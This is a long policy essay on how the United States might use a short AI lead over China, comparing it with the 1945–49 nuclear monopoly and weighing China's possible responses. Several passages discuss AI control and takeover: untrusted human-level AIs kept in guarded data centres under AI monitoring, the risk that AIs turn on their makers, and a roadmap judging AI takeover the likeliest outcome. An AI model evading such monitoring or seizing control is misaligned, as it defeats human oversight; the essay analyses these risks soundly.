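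Even a two- or three-year delay could still be very valuable if the alternative were a hostile superintelligence, but it has to be achieved without a major war. Marsh thinks sabotage gains much less time than a deal and could plausibly start a third world war. If the leader loses its lead before the rival has given up, it faces a country with similar technology and good reason to retaliate.

### Denying chips and knowledge

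Denial is already American policy, and Anthropic wants Washington to tighten it enough to secure a lasting lead of 12 to 24 months.

To secure such a lead, the United States would first have to slow China down. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind at the end of 2026 and Washington wants them to be 18 months behind at the end of 2028. China could then make only 12 months' worth of American progress in those 24 months, so denial would have to hold it to half the American pace. After that, China could move as fast as the United States and the gap would stay at 18 months.

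But a constant gap does not contain China in Adler's sense, because China still reaches every capability eventually. Keeping China permanently below a dangerous level is much harder. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a country with an eighth of what it needs today will have enough in three years. To prevent this, Washington would have to halve its limit on China's computing power every year, and after ten years the limit would be about a thousandth of what it was at the start. Long before then, the controls would have to cover computers that universities and small companies use.

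The main attraction of denial is that it doesn't require China's agreement, but it does depend on China failing to get around the controls and not retaliating. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach could set off a conflict and upend progress towards global rules on AI safety. Denial also works only until China makes enough good chips of its own, at which point the United States has lost both the lead and the means it used to preserve it.

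According to Marsh, members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether export controls do more good than harm. A longer lead would let the United States spend more on safety without falling behind, and it might persuade China to negotiate. But the US government would also feel that it was winning, and so be less inclined to negotiate itself. Whether export controls make a deal more likely depends on which government is more reluctant to negotiate.

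### Trading the lead for verified limits

Plan A is the most fully developed version of a trade. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls it, at its most basic, an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. Similar proposals date back to the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the new scenario, explains how the deal would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

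In the scenario, the US government realises that AI is getting out of control but that China would gain an advantage if only the US slowed down, so it proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it shares some of this fear and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Since neither side trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies can design or make them. Then they track down the chips that already exist. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and many of the others can be traced through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites, where each country can check what the other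 is doing with them.

Some of the monitoring equipment still has to be built. Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It describes a scheme that would combine special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a shared facility that both sides trust, which could check computations without revealing their contents. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost at most 1% more.

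From the early 2030s, the two countries gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. Existing companies still train the models and sell them around the world. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses AI development at about the level of the best human experts, and very large numbers of AIs at that level work on making more advanced systems safe. Because these AIs may not be trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and humans investigate anything suspicious.

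If the research succeeds, governments hand final control over things like nuclear weapons to AI systems around 2040, while people still decide ordinary policy. If it fails, the pause can continue. Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, a risk he compares to Russian roulette, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

#### Why the plan doesn't simply stop AI

Alexander gives several reasons to keep moving. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a project that needs a giant data centre today may eventually fit in a university laboratory, where inspectors would struggle to find it.

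Hidden chips set another time limit. If China secretly kept 1.5% of its chips, these would need 67 years at constant efficiency to do as much computing as all of China's chips could do in one. But if better algorithms made each chip twice as productive every year, the hidden chips would need only about five and a half years. The project's own, more detailed estimate is that a hidden programme would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage and would have less than a 10% chance of success.

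How long the deal stays safe therefore depends heavily on algorithms, and one of Plan A's own requirements could shorten that time. Companies must publish nearly all their research so that everyone can see whether it is dangerous, which would also make it available to a hidden programme. The project hopes that companies will put less effort into finding better algorithms if they can't keep them secret, but plenty of past breakthroughs came from researchers who published freely.

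A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's website adds that China would gain from slowing America down even if its hidden programme failed. That makes a small hidden programme look like a worthwhile precaution, although China would risk losing a deal that serves it well.

Under Plan A, the two sides would arrange for the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. Otherwise, countries that went back to racing would have ten or a hundred times as many chips as before, so the race would be even faster. Destroying the data centres might restore the old balance in chips, but the published research would still be known. By then, dozens of companies in many countries might know how to build what only a few could build before.

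#### The price on each side

China and the United States would each have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres and accept the common ceiling. The United States would also lose its lead, because Plan A deliberately lets other countries and companies catch up.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks this makes the deal unacceptable in Washington. China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. If the United States tried to keep a decisive advantage, China would see the deal as containment. Better inspections can't resolve this, because the two countries disagree about how much power each should end up with.

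Kokotajlo answers that Americans have their own reasons to slow down. He thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on their makers, a danger that nuclear weapons hardly pose. Superintelligence could also help a president or a company take over the United States. Someone who believes this would consider Plan A worthwhile even without concessions from China. But someone who expects AI to remain controllable will agree with Friedman, so the deal's political prospects depend on how many people in Washington come to share Kokotajlo's fears.

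Many people reject a more basic premise, that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom thezvi quotes, finds the scenario implausible for this reason. If he is right, the United States would be giving up a commercial lead and accepting heavy restrictions to avoid a danger that does not exist.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the opposite worry. He expects researchers and their AIs to agree on wrong answers to the safety problem and then go ahead. He prefers Plan S, though he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch. Plan S would be simpler to explain and perhaps easier to enforce, if it included dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. Its weakness is that a hidden programme would gain more ground if its rivals had stopped developing AI. A hundred thousand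 secret chips might matter little under Plan A, where the legal projects have far more, but could be decisive after a complete shutdown.

### Spending the lead on safety

A leader that can't get a deal could still use its lead to be more careful. Aschenbrenner's plan and Amodei's recent proposals both include this. In Plan C a single company does it, and the project's roadmap for such a company describes what it would use the lead for and when.

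The company keeps developing AI until its systems are good enough, in principle, to take over both AI research and the safety work, then pauses. Pausing late helps because stronger AIs can do more of the safety research and are better subjects to study, but the company has to keep control of them until the pause. It uses most of its lead on the pause and saves the rest, since the next systems will also need some care. Then it hands management of further development to the AIs.

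This use is easy to start because the rival doesn't have to accept anything, but it takes time. Kokotajlo thinks that people working alone might not solve the safety problem in a decade, and that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might need a few years. He finds the idea of doing it in three months absurd. By his estimate, a lead of four to eight months is far too short. The roadmap itself says that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and recommends the plan only for a company with no better choice.

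The plan also doesn't settle what to do about competitors. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the AIs in charge would still have to deal with competitors whose systems might be unsafe. They could give away the safety methods, outrun the competitors, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Giving the methods away works best if they add little expense or delay. A competitor in a hurry will ignore them if they make a system much more expensive or much slower to build. The leader will then have used up its lead and will again have to choose between coercion and a deal.

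Still, knowledge about safety remains after a lead is lost, and the roadmap describes an extreme way to use this. A company could stop improving its models, let others overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research for whoever ends up in front. The roadmap expresses doubt that any chief executive would agree to this.

The United States could slow down and lose almost none of its lead if Chinese progress comes mostly from stolen or leaked American models and methods. In that case, the roadmap suggests, American companies could match China's pace. Kokotajlo believes that much of China's progress depends on America's, and he now wants Washington to regulate American companies first and invite China to follow. China would catch up under that policy if he is wrong about the dependence.

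### Growing richer and better defended

The least ambitious use is to accept that China will catch up and to use the time before then as well as possible. This requires no minimum lead and nothing from China, and whatever the United States builds in that time will remain after China catches up.

A short lead, however, would make little difference to wealth. Gwern imagined a year of growth at 10% or more. At exactly 10%, the American economy would end the year about 7% larger than at its usual pace, which would hardly change the balance of power. Growth in *AI 2040* is much faster, and it becomes dangerous. Alexander calculates that if the two economies started out equal, and America's grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. China would then have reason to fear the United States, so in Plan A the two countries agree to limit growth.

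Better defences may be a stronger reason to want even a few months' lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends technologies that would help society withstand and recover from AI disruption. Adler also wants to harden the world against powerful AI, since countries have less reason to race if a rival's system can do less harm. The clearest example is computer security. By AISI's figures, American defenders who get the best models first have about four to seven months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar skill. Those repairs remain in place after the lead ends, and they don't threaten China in the way that missile interceptors might.

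Other threats may be harder to defend against. Matolcsi once asked a well-known AI safety researcher how superintelligence would protect people from engineered diseases. The researcher first suggested large, comfortable bunkers, and then tiny robots that doctors would inject into everyone. Matolcsi expects voters to reject both and ask why their government doesn't stop other countries from making the diseases. If he is right, a country that sets out only to defend itself may end up coercing others. And if AI makes attack easier than defence, being richer will not protect the United States from a China that has caught up.

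### Stopping once nobody can resist

Suppose one of these uses gives a single state or coalition military power that no other can resist, a condition known as unipolarity. Matolcsi argued in 2026 that the winner should then stop developing more advanced AI for a long time. He would prefer that development stop much sooner, but under unipolarity the winner could no longer use the usual excuse for continuing, that it has to beat a rival.

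He thinks unipolarity will probably come within our lifetimes, because he finds it hard to believe that hostile great powers would build ever better AI forever without any of them gaining a decisive advantage and using it. In Plans B and C, one side could achieve unipolarity by winning a war. He thinks even Plan A probably leads to unipolarity, since the coalition would eventually have to make sure that none of the nine nuclear powers could attack it. It might offer holdouts protection and a larger share of the wealth, but it would have to disarm or defend against any country that refused.

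Matolcsi argues for stopping before superintelligence because going further would require people to trust AI far more. To keep the peace and prevent anyone from building superintelligence, an AI needs a narrow set of goals and roughly the abilities of a very capable human. Even this takes a lot of trust, because the AI would need enough military power to stop a country that tried to leave the arrangement. If development continued to superintelligence, people would have to trust each generation of AI to build a wiser and equally loyal successor, while its thinking moved further beyond anything they could follow. Matolcsi would accept the first risk if he had to, but would leave the second to later generations of people. To prevent permanent stagnation, he suggests fixing dates in advance. For example, development might resume after 100 years, and the first ship to settle other stars might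 leave after 200, unless 80% of people voted against it.

One reader questioned whether unipolarity is as likely as Matolcsi thinks, citing the AI researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that it seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000 the world would have a global war, a world government or a collapse in population, none of which happened. Matolcsi replied that military technology advanced more slowly than Russell expected, since nobody found a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, and that AI will speed it up again. But the reader pointed out that the superpowers also agreed to limit missile defences, the sort of cooperation Russell had ruled out. Matolcsi's forecast has the same weakness, because states that expect unipolarity may agree to prevent it.

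Another objection is that the winner might care more about staying in power than about improving the world, and could use the pause to make its rule permanent. The reader who raised this would sooner trust a thoughtful AI than today's political leaders or heads of AI companies. Matolcsi admits that the world could stagnate, but considers this a smaller danger than rushing into superintelligence. His fixed dates don't really answer the objection, since a ruler that nobody can resist can cancel the vote or change the dates. A long pause under unipolarity would be safe only if something restrained the winner, and by definition no other state would be able to do that.

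### Uses that rule each other out

The United States could combine some of the five uses, but it could not combine them all or try each in turn until one worked, because some of the larger choices would undermine others. Repairing computer networks and researching verification are compatible with almost any other use. The recommendations on Noahpinion include both extending the American lead and preparing to verify agreements, and a government can fund both.

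The clearest conflict is between sabotage and a deal. A deal requires China to reveal where its chips are and let foreigners inspect them. If the United States has just attacked Chinese data centres, China will want to hide and scatter its chips, and will fear that disclosing their locations would help the United States target them. Marsh expects that after years of racing, an agreement would be harder to verify, and the two sides would know less about each other and have more to lose.

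Long-term denial does some of the same damage, because it pushes China to make its own chips, which don't appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records. Suppose inspectors could trace 98.5% of the foreign-made chips in China but only 90% of the Chinese-made ones, and Chinese-made chips were 40% of the total. The hidden share would rise from 1.5% to about 5%. If improvements in algorithms doubled the value of each chip every year, the hidden chips would then take less than four years, instead of five and a half, to match a year's work by all of China's chips.

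Denying China chips can still give the US leverage in negotiations if it is willing to stop. Washington could offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections, as long as it had not committed to keeping them forever. A government that wants a permanent lead can't make that offer, and any deal it proposed would require China to accept permanent second place.

A leader also can't use the same months both to pause for safety and to widen its lead. Plan B tries to get around this by building a lead of a year or more first and pausing later. That could work, but the government would have to stop racing just when the race is going best for it, and it may have told the public for years that nothing matters more than staying in front.

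This trade-off applies much more to long pauses than to ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is hard to tell whether they slow America down at all. If so, companies can do a lot of testing without giving up much of the lead.

The order of these choices matters because some are hard to undo. The United States could turn to sabotage if negotiation failed, but the reverse would be difficult. Marsh recommends starting to plan for a deal as soon as possible, with a first agreement that only makes each side's progress and large data centres visible to the other. Neither country would have to slow down yet, so the United States would still have its lead while it found out whether China was willing to go further.

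## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a test case

The United States has held a lead like this before. From August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, no other country had nuclear weapons. The monopoly lasted just over four years, six to twelve times as long as the lead that American AI models seemed to have in 2026. Some Americans wanted to trade the bomb for international control, others wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had one, and others wanted to use the bomb to put pressure on Moscow, but the government mostly just kept the bomb.

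### A monopoly with few bombs

For much of the monopoly, the United States had hardly any bombs to use. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| **1945** | 2 | 6 |
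| **1946** | 9 | 11 |
| **1947** | 13 | 32 |
| **1948** | 50 | 110 |
| **1949** | 170 | 235 |

Even these numbers may overstate the arsenal. In early 1947 it probably held parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. Very few people knew this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

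The slow start was partly due to indecision. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, at first thought long-range plans should wait until Congress passed a law on atomic energy. With no law in sight, he kept the essential scientists and told the Los Alamos laboratory to continue improving the bomb, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). He admitted that this would partly commit his successors.

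By September 1945, military planners had picked out 66 Soviet cities as targets, far more than the US atomic stockpile could cover. The areas containing these cities produced 95% of Soviet aircraft and 97% of Soviet tanks. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the later war plans code-named Pincher, Broiler and Crankshaft, which all began with an atomic air attack on Soviet industry. The planners saw the bomb as a more effective form of the bombing used against Germany and Japan, so they still expected to need armies and navies.

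The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee under General H. R. Harmon what such an attack would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949) estimated the effects of bombing 70 cities, generously assuming that every bomb got through. The attack could kill up to 2.7 million people, injure four million more and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but it would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight, and the army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East before it ran short of fuel. Even so, the committee wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

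The Joint Chiefs considered the psychological predictions only informed opinion, but their own plans were no more hopeful. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the plan they approved in December 1949 assumed that the Western allies would lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944. By Bostrom's standard, the nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage.

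### Trading the bomb for control

American officials knew that the monopoly would end, since scientists elsewhere could discover the same physics. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) considers this a major reason why they tried to trade the monopoly for international control while they still had something to trade.

The first version was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, by the diplomat Dean Acheson's committee and a board of expert consultants led by David Lilienthal. It proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make bombs, wherever they were. The consultants opposed leaving the plants in national hands and relying on inspectors, because most steps towards a bomb are also steps towards peaceful atomic power. The report left out punishments to avoid suggesting that Washington distrusted Moscow.

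Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. The Senate trusted Baruch, who had promised its Foreign Relations Committee no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. He kept most of the report but added penalties. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, any violation would bring "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with a different plan.

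| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Control and inspection** | An international authority owns or controls dangerous activities and inspects the rest | A committee studies how to check compliance |
| **Sanctions** | Punishment that no country can veto | Each country passes laws against violators, and the veto stays |
| **Order** | Controls first, then the United States gives up its bombs in stages | A ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months, then controls |

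The order of steps was especially hard to settle because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If the deal then collapsed, only the Americans would know how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its main counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone could check whether Moscow was building bombs in secret.

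Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Moscow softened its position slightly. A Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But a Soviet diplomat privately told an aide to Baruch that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

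Washington did not compromise much either. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that Baruch at one point gave Gromyko three days to agree. On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

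A better offer would probably have failed too. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. But the Americans never tested this. Wu criticises them for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union would need to accept it.

### Striking first

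Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. Gentile explains that air force theorists thought it best to strike first because nobody had a complete defence against bombers. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, held that an enemy who built a force meant to destroy the United States had already committed an act of war, so attacking that force was self-defence. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini also wanted the country to redefine aggression so that the United States could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs marked the board's passages on this for Truman and told him that the decision was political.

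Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile attributes the refusal to wage preventive war partly to an American ideal of never striking first, which made even supporters of preventive war cautious about how they argued for it. In August 1950, after the Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards and lost his post.

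The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also favoured an immediate attack. Gwern says this plan could have worked in theory but was never going to happen. The Harmon committee's findings make it doubtful that the plan would have worked even in theory. An attack might have delayed the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet army could have taken much of Western Europe in response. The United States would then have had to conquer and occupy the Soviet Union, or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt. American forces also lacked information about many of their targets. After the target list grew to 123, they had enough material to strike only 60.

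Bertrand Russell's aims are harder to establish. *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, a volume of his papers, notes that he was already arguing for forcing a world government on other countries in August 1945. *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* (Trainer, 2005) compares this to Thomas Hobbes's view that people need a ruler to stop them from attacking each other, which Russell applied to states. In November 1948 Russell gave a speech at Westminster School in London that some listeners took as support for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. On a milder reading, he wanted the United States to threaten war so that Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan, which he considered generous. The two readings are closer than they look, because a threat of war works only if the other side believes it, and a government that makes one has to decide what to do if the other side refuses.

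### What pressure achieved

Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb, according to Holloway, but both governments had it in mind. In September 1945 the Americans hoped it would make the Soviets more willing to compromise at a meeting of foreign ministers in London. Stalin instead told his diplomats to be stubborn, because he thought any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The most open use of the bomb in diplomacy came in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, when Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. He meant to signal that America might defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, although these aircraft had not been modified to carry them.

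Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more careful about starting a war but less willing to compromise. It also gave the Americans the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe. Wu is harsher, arguing that the bomb was too powerful to be useful in the political struggles of those years, in which communists took control of much of Eastern Europe and won the civil war in China.

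Nobody can know what Stalin would have done if the Americans had not had the bomb, so Wu may underrate how much the bomb held him back. Still, the monopoly seems to have been better at protecting what the United States and its allies already had than at changing Soviet behaviour. It lends some support to Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that China talks about AI because it is behind. In December 1945 the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing to set up the UN's atomic energy commission, but they did not accept American terms.

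### How the monopoly ended

The United States tried to keep its methods secret, though not consistently. In August 1945 it published the Smyth report, which explained the basic science of the bomb. A year later Congress passed a law so strict that it ruled out the help Britain expected under secret wartime agreements, even though British scientists had worked on the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

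The Soviet Union had better sources than the Smyth report. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave it secret information from inside the American project. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong forum post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, the United States also simply handed the Soviet Union a great deal through Lend-Lease, its programme for supplying wartime allies.

The atomic test of August 1949 came 20 months after the Soviet government's original target date, but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Some officers' forecasts were more accurate. In January 1947, for example, General Albert Wedemeyer warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years.

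Spying could shorten the design work but not supply plutonium, and the Soviet Union had enough for a second bomb only in November 1949 and for a third at the end of December. The United States already had 170 weapons by the official count, and it had 299 in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953. It was therefore much better able to devastate the Soviet Union after the monopoly than during it. Losing the monopoly still alarmed Washington, because even a few bombs on American cities would be a disaster, however many the United States could drop in return.

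Truman responded by starting another race. In January 1950 he announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design nine months later and a full equivalent in November 1955. The second lead lasted three years at most, and the United States did not use it to get a settlement either.

### Russell's forecast

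Russell argued that if things drifted, the quarrel between Russia and the West would continue until Russia had a considerable store of bombs, and then there would be an atomic war. In *The Future of Mankind*, an essay from about 1951, he made the broader forecast that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", the century would end in human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a single world government. One of Matolcsi's readers cited this forecast against him.

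People still disagree about why he was wrong. UnHerd (2021) offers divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism among its suggestions.

Matolcsi's explanation, a slowdown in military technology, doesn't fit the 1950s very well. One American test in 1954 was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and it made political leaders more careful. At the 1955 Geneva summit, President Eisenhower told the Soviets that a country using such weapons risked destroying itself. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, went home encouraged that his enemies probably feared him as much as he feared them. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s the leaders of each nuclear power knew that nuclear war was unacceptable, and knew that the others knew it too.

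Matolcsi agrees that this change of mind mattered, but he attributes it to the lack of a reliable missile defence. That part of his argument is stronger. Leaders grew cautious as bombs got bigger because they had no way to stop them, and an AI-built missile shield might remove that reason for caution.

Russell may also have been unlucky rather than badly wrong. Matolcsi thinks that in 1951 the chance of either a nuclear war or something close to a world government by 2000 was about 50%. A single half-century in which neither happened can't rule out that estimate, though it counts against anyone who was nearly certain. Another commenter argued that Russell was half right, since the United States had no serious rival in 2000. Matolcsi rejects this because Russia and China still had nuclear weapons, so the United States could not have forced them to obey.

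### What carries over to AI

The United States could use little of its lead, and this may be the most useful parallel. Halfway through the monopoly it had at most about 30 bombs, and it had spent the first year arguing over who should control them. Because the lead lasted four years, there was time for that delay, but a similar delay would use up all of a lead of four to eight months.

Rivals can also copy AI, as they did the bomb, and may find it easier. A country that stole a bomb design saved some research but still had to build reactors and plants to produce the plutonium, whereas a country that steals a model's weights has the finished product. Peaceful and military work also overlap in AI, as they did in atomic energy.

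The reluctance to strike first is a less certain parallel. Truman refused to start a war that would have killed millions. Sabotaging a data centre might kill nobody, so a future president could find it much easier to approve, even if it led to an unintended war.

Advocates of racing can fairly object that an AI lead could achieve more than the nuclear monopoly did. An atomic bomb does not help anyone design the next one, but in an intelligence explosion the leader might solve in weeks the kind of problem that left the Harmon committee pessimistic. The nuclear case can't show whether this will happen, but it does suggest that a leader should find out what its advantage can achieve before relying on it, since the Harmon committee finished its work only three months before the Soviet test.

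Ownership is another difference. In 1946 the American government could offer to put its whole atomic industry under an international authority because it controlled that industry. Private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them around the world. Holding the lead is therefore more profitable than it was with the bomb, and those companies have a reason to oppose any deal that trades the lead away.

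AI systems are also harder to count than nuclear weapons. Outsiders did not know how many bombs the United States had, but they knew that a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which come from mines and large plants that an international authority could own. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they have many harmless uses, and the owner of a finished model can copy it any number of times.

Stalin had no reason to fear that his own bombs would turn against him, but Chinese and American leaders may both come to fear losing control of their AI. That difference makes a deal more likely than it was in 1946.

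The military balance is much less favourable to the United States now than it was during the nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until 1949, and Washington still could not get it to abandon its bomb programme. China already has a nuclear arsenal, so it could back its resistance to American pressure over AI with the threat of nuclear retaliation.

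## How China and other states would respond

Nuclear retaliation is the most extreme of China's possible responses to an American lead in AI. Which one China chooses will depend heavily on whether its leaders believe they are in a race to AGI. Public evidence suggests that most of them do not, at least not yet.

### Whether China is racing now

Chan testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. Their main programme for this is the AI Plus initiative. Robots are a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan compares only one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, the drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

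*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, similarly describes Chinese companies as deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, for example, has more than 100 million daily users. Graylin also reports that when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get permission to buy them. In spring 2026, remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had not sold any. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably have bought every chip it could, but Beijing seems to have cared more about finding customers for Chinese chipmakers.

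Rendall and colleagues add that China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they limit their own claim to what China says and does in public.

Some evidence points the other way, beyond the stated AGI ambitions of the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Graylin stresses that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with each other and mostly act for commercial reasons, but accepts that the state can redirect them when it sees a critical national interest. The state recently pressed some leading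 companies to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. So if Beijing decided it needed AGI, it would have companies ready to try.

Graylin compares the AI race to a stag hunt in which the United States chases superintelligence alone while China catches hares by putting ordinary AI to use. The comparison assumes that the United States will fail alone. If it might succeed, China has more to worry about than the comparison implies.

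### What could change Beijing's mind

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. A visible American breakthrough could change that, such as an AI that completed months of research by itself or broke into well-defended military networks. IAPS expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent it, so Beijing might learn of a breakthrough before the public did.

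*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes games in which American players advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Players who thought that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Chinese officials who came to believe the same might well react the same way.

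American rhetoric could also persuade Beijing to race, even without a breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe a race is under way. Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China won gives Chinese officials an argument for trying to win.

Experts disagree about whether it would be safer for China to know where American AI stands. In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which each side has to guess what the other has. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. A clear breakthrough would reduce the guesswork, but it would also give China a stronger reason to act. If Chinese leaders wrongly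 remained sceptical, they might not react until the American lead was large, and by then milder responses might be useless.

### What each response would cost and achieve

China could combine several responses, and would probably try the less drastic ones before it risked a war. The estimates in the table assume the American lead is still only months.

| Response | Cost to China | Effect on the American lead |
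|---|---|---|
| **Crash programme** | Money, and chips taken from other uses | Could cut it by months |
| **Rare earth controls** | Lost exports, and buyers who look elsewhere | None directly, but could win China access to chips |
| **A bloc around open models** | Some lost revenue | Little in models, more in adoption |
| **Sabotage** | Low if hidden, high if traced | Probably cuts it by weeks or months |
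| **Attack on data centres** | Retaliation, perhaps nuclear war | Could erase it for a time |
| **Taiwan crisis** | Sanctions, and perhaps a major war | Could cut off many new American chips |

#### A crash programme

The quickest way for Beijing to speed up would be to pool the chips Chinese companies already have. If five companies had equal shares, a single project using all the chips would have five times as much computing power as any one of them. A company that doubled its chips every year would need about two years and four months to gain as much. But China could pool its companies' chips only once, and the companies would have to stop serving most of their customers. China would also lose some of the competition that produced DeepSeek, whose methods, according to Graylin, surprised both governments in January 2025.

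Adding chips would take longer. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them, which uses more electricity, but China has plenty of that. The main bottleneck is a shortage of factories that can make advanced chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that such factories need, but commercial use is probably years away. China has aimed to lead the world in chips since 2014, so even a well-funded national effort can take more than a decade.

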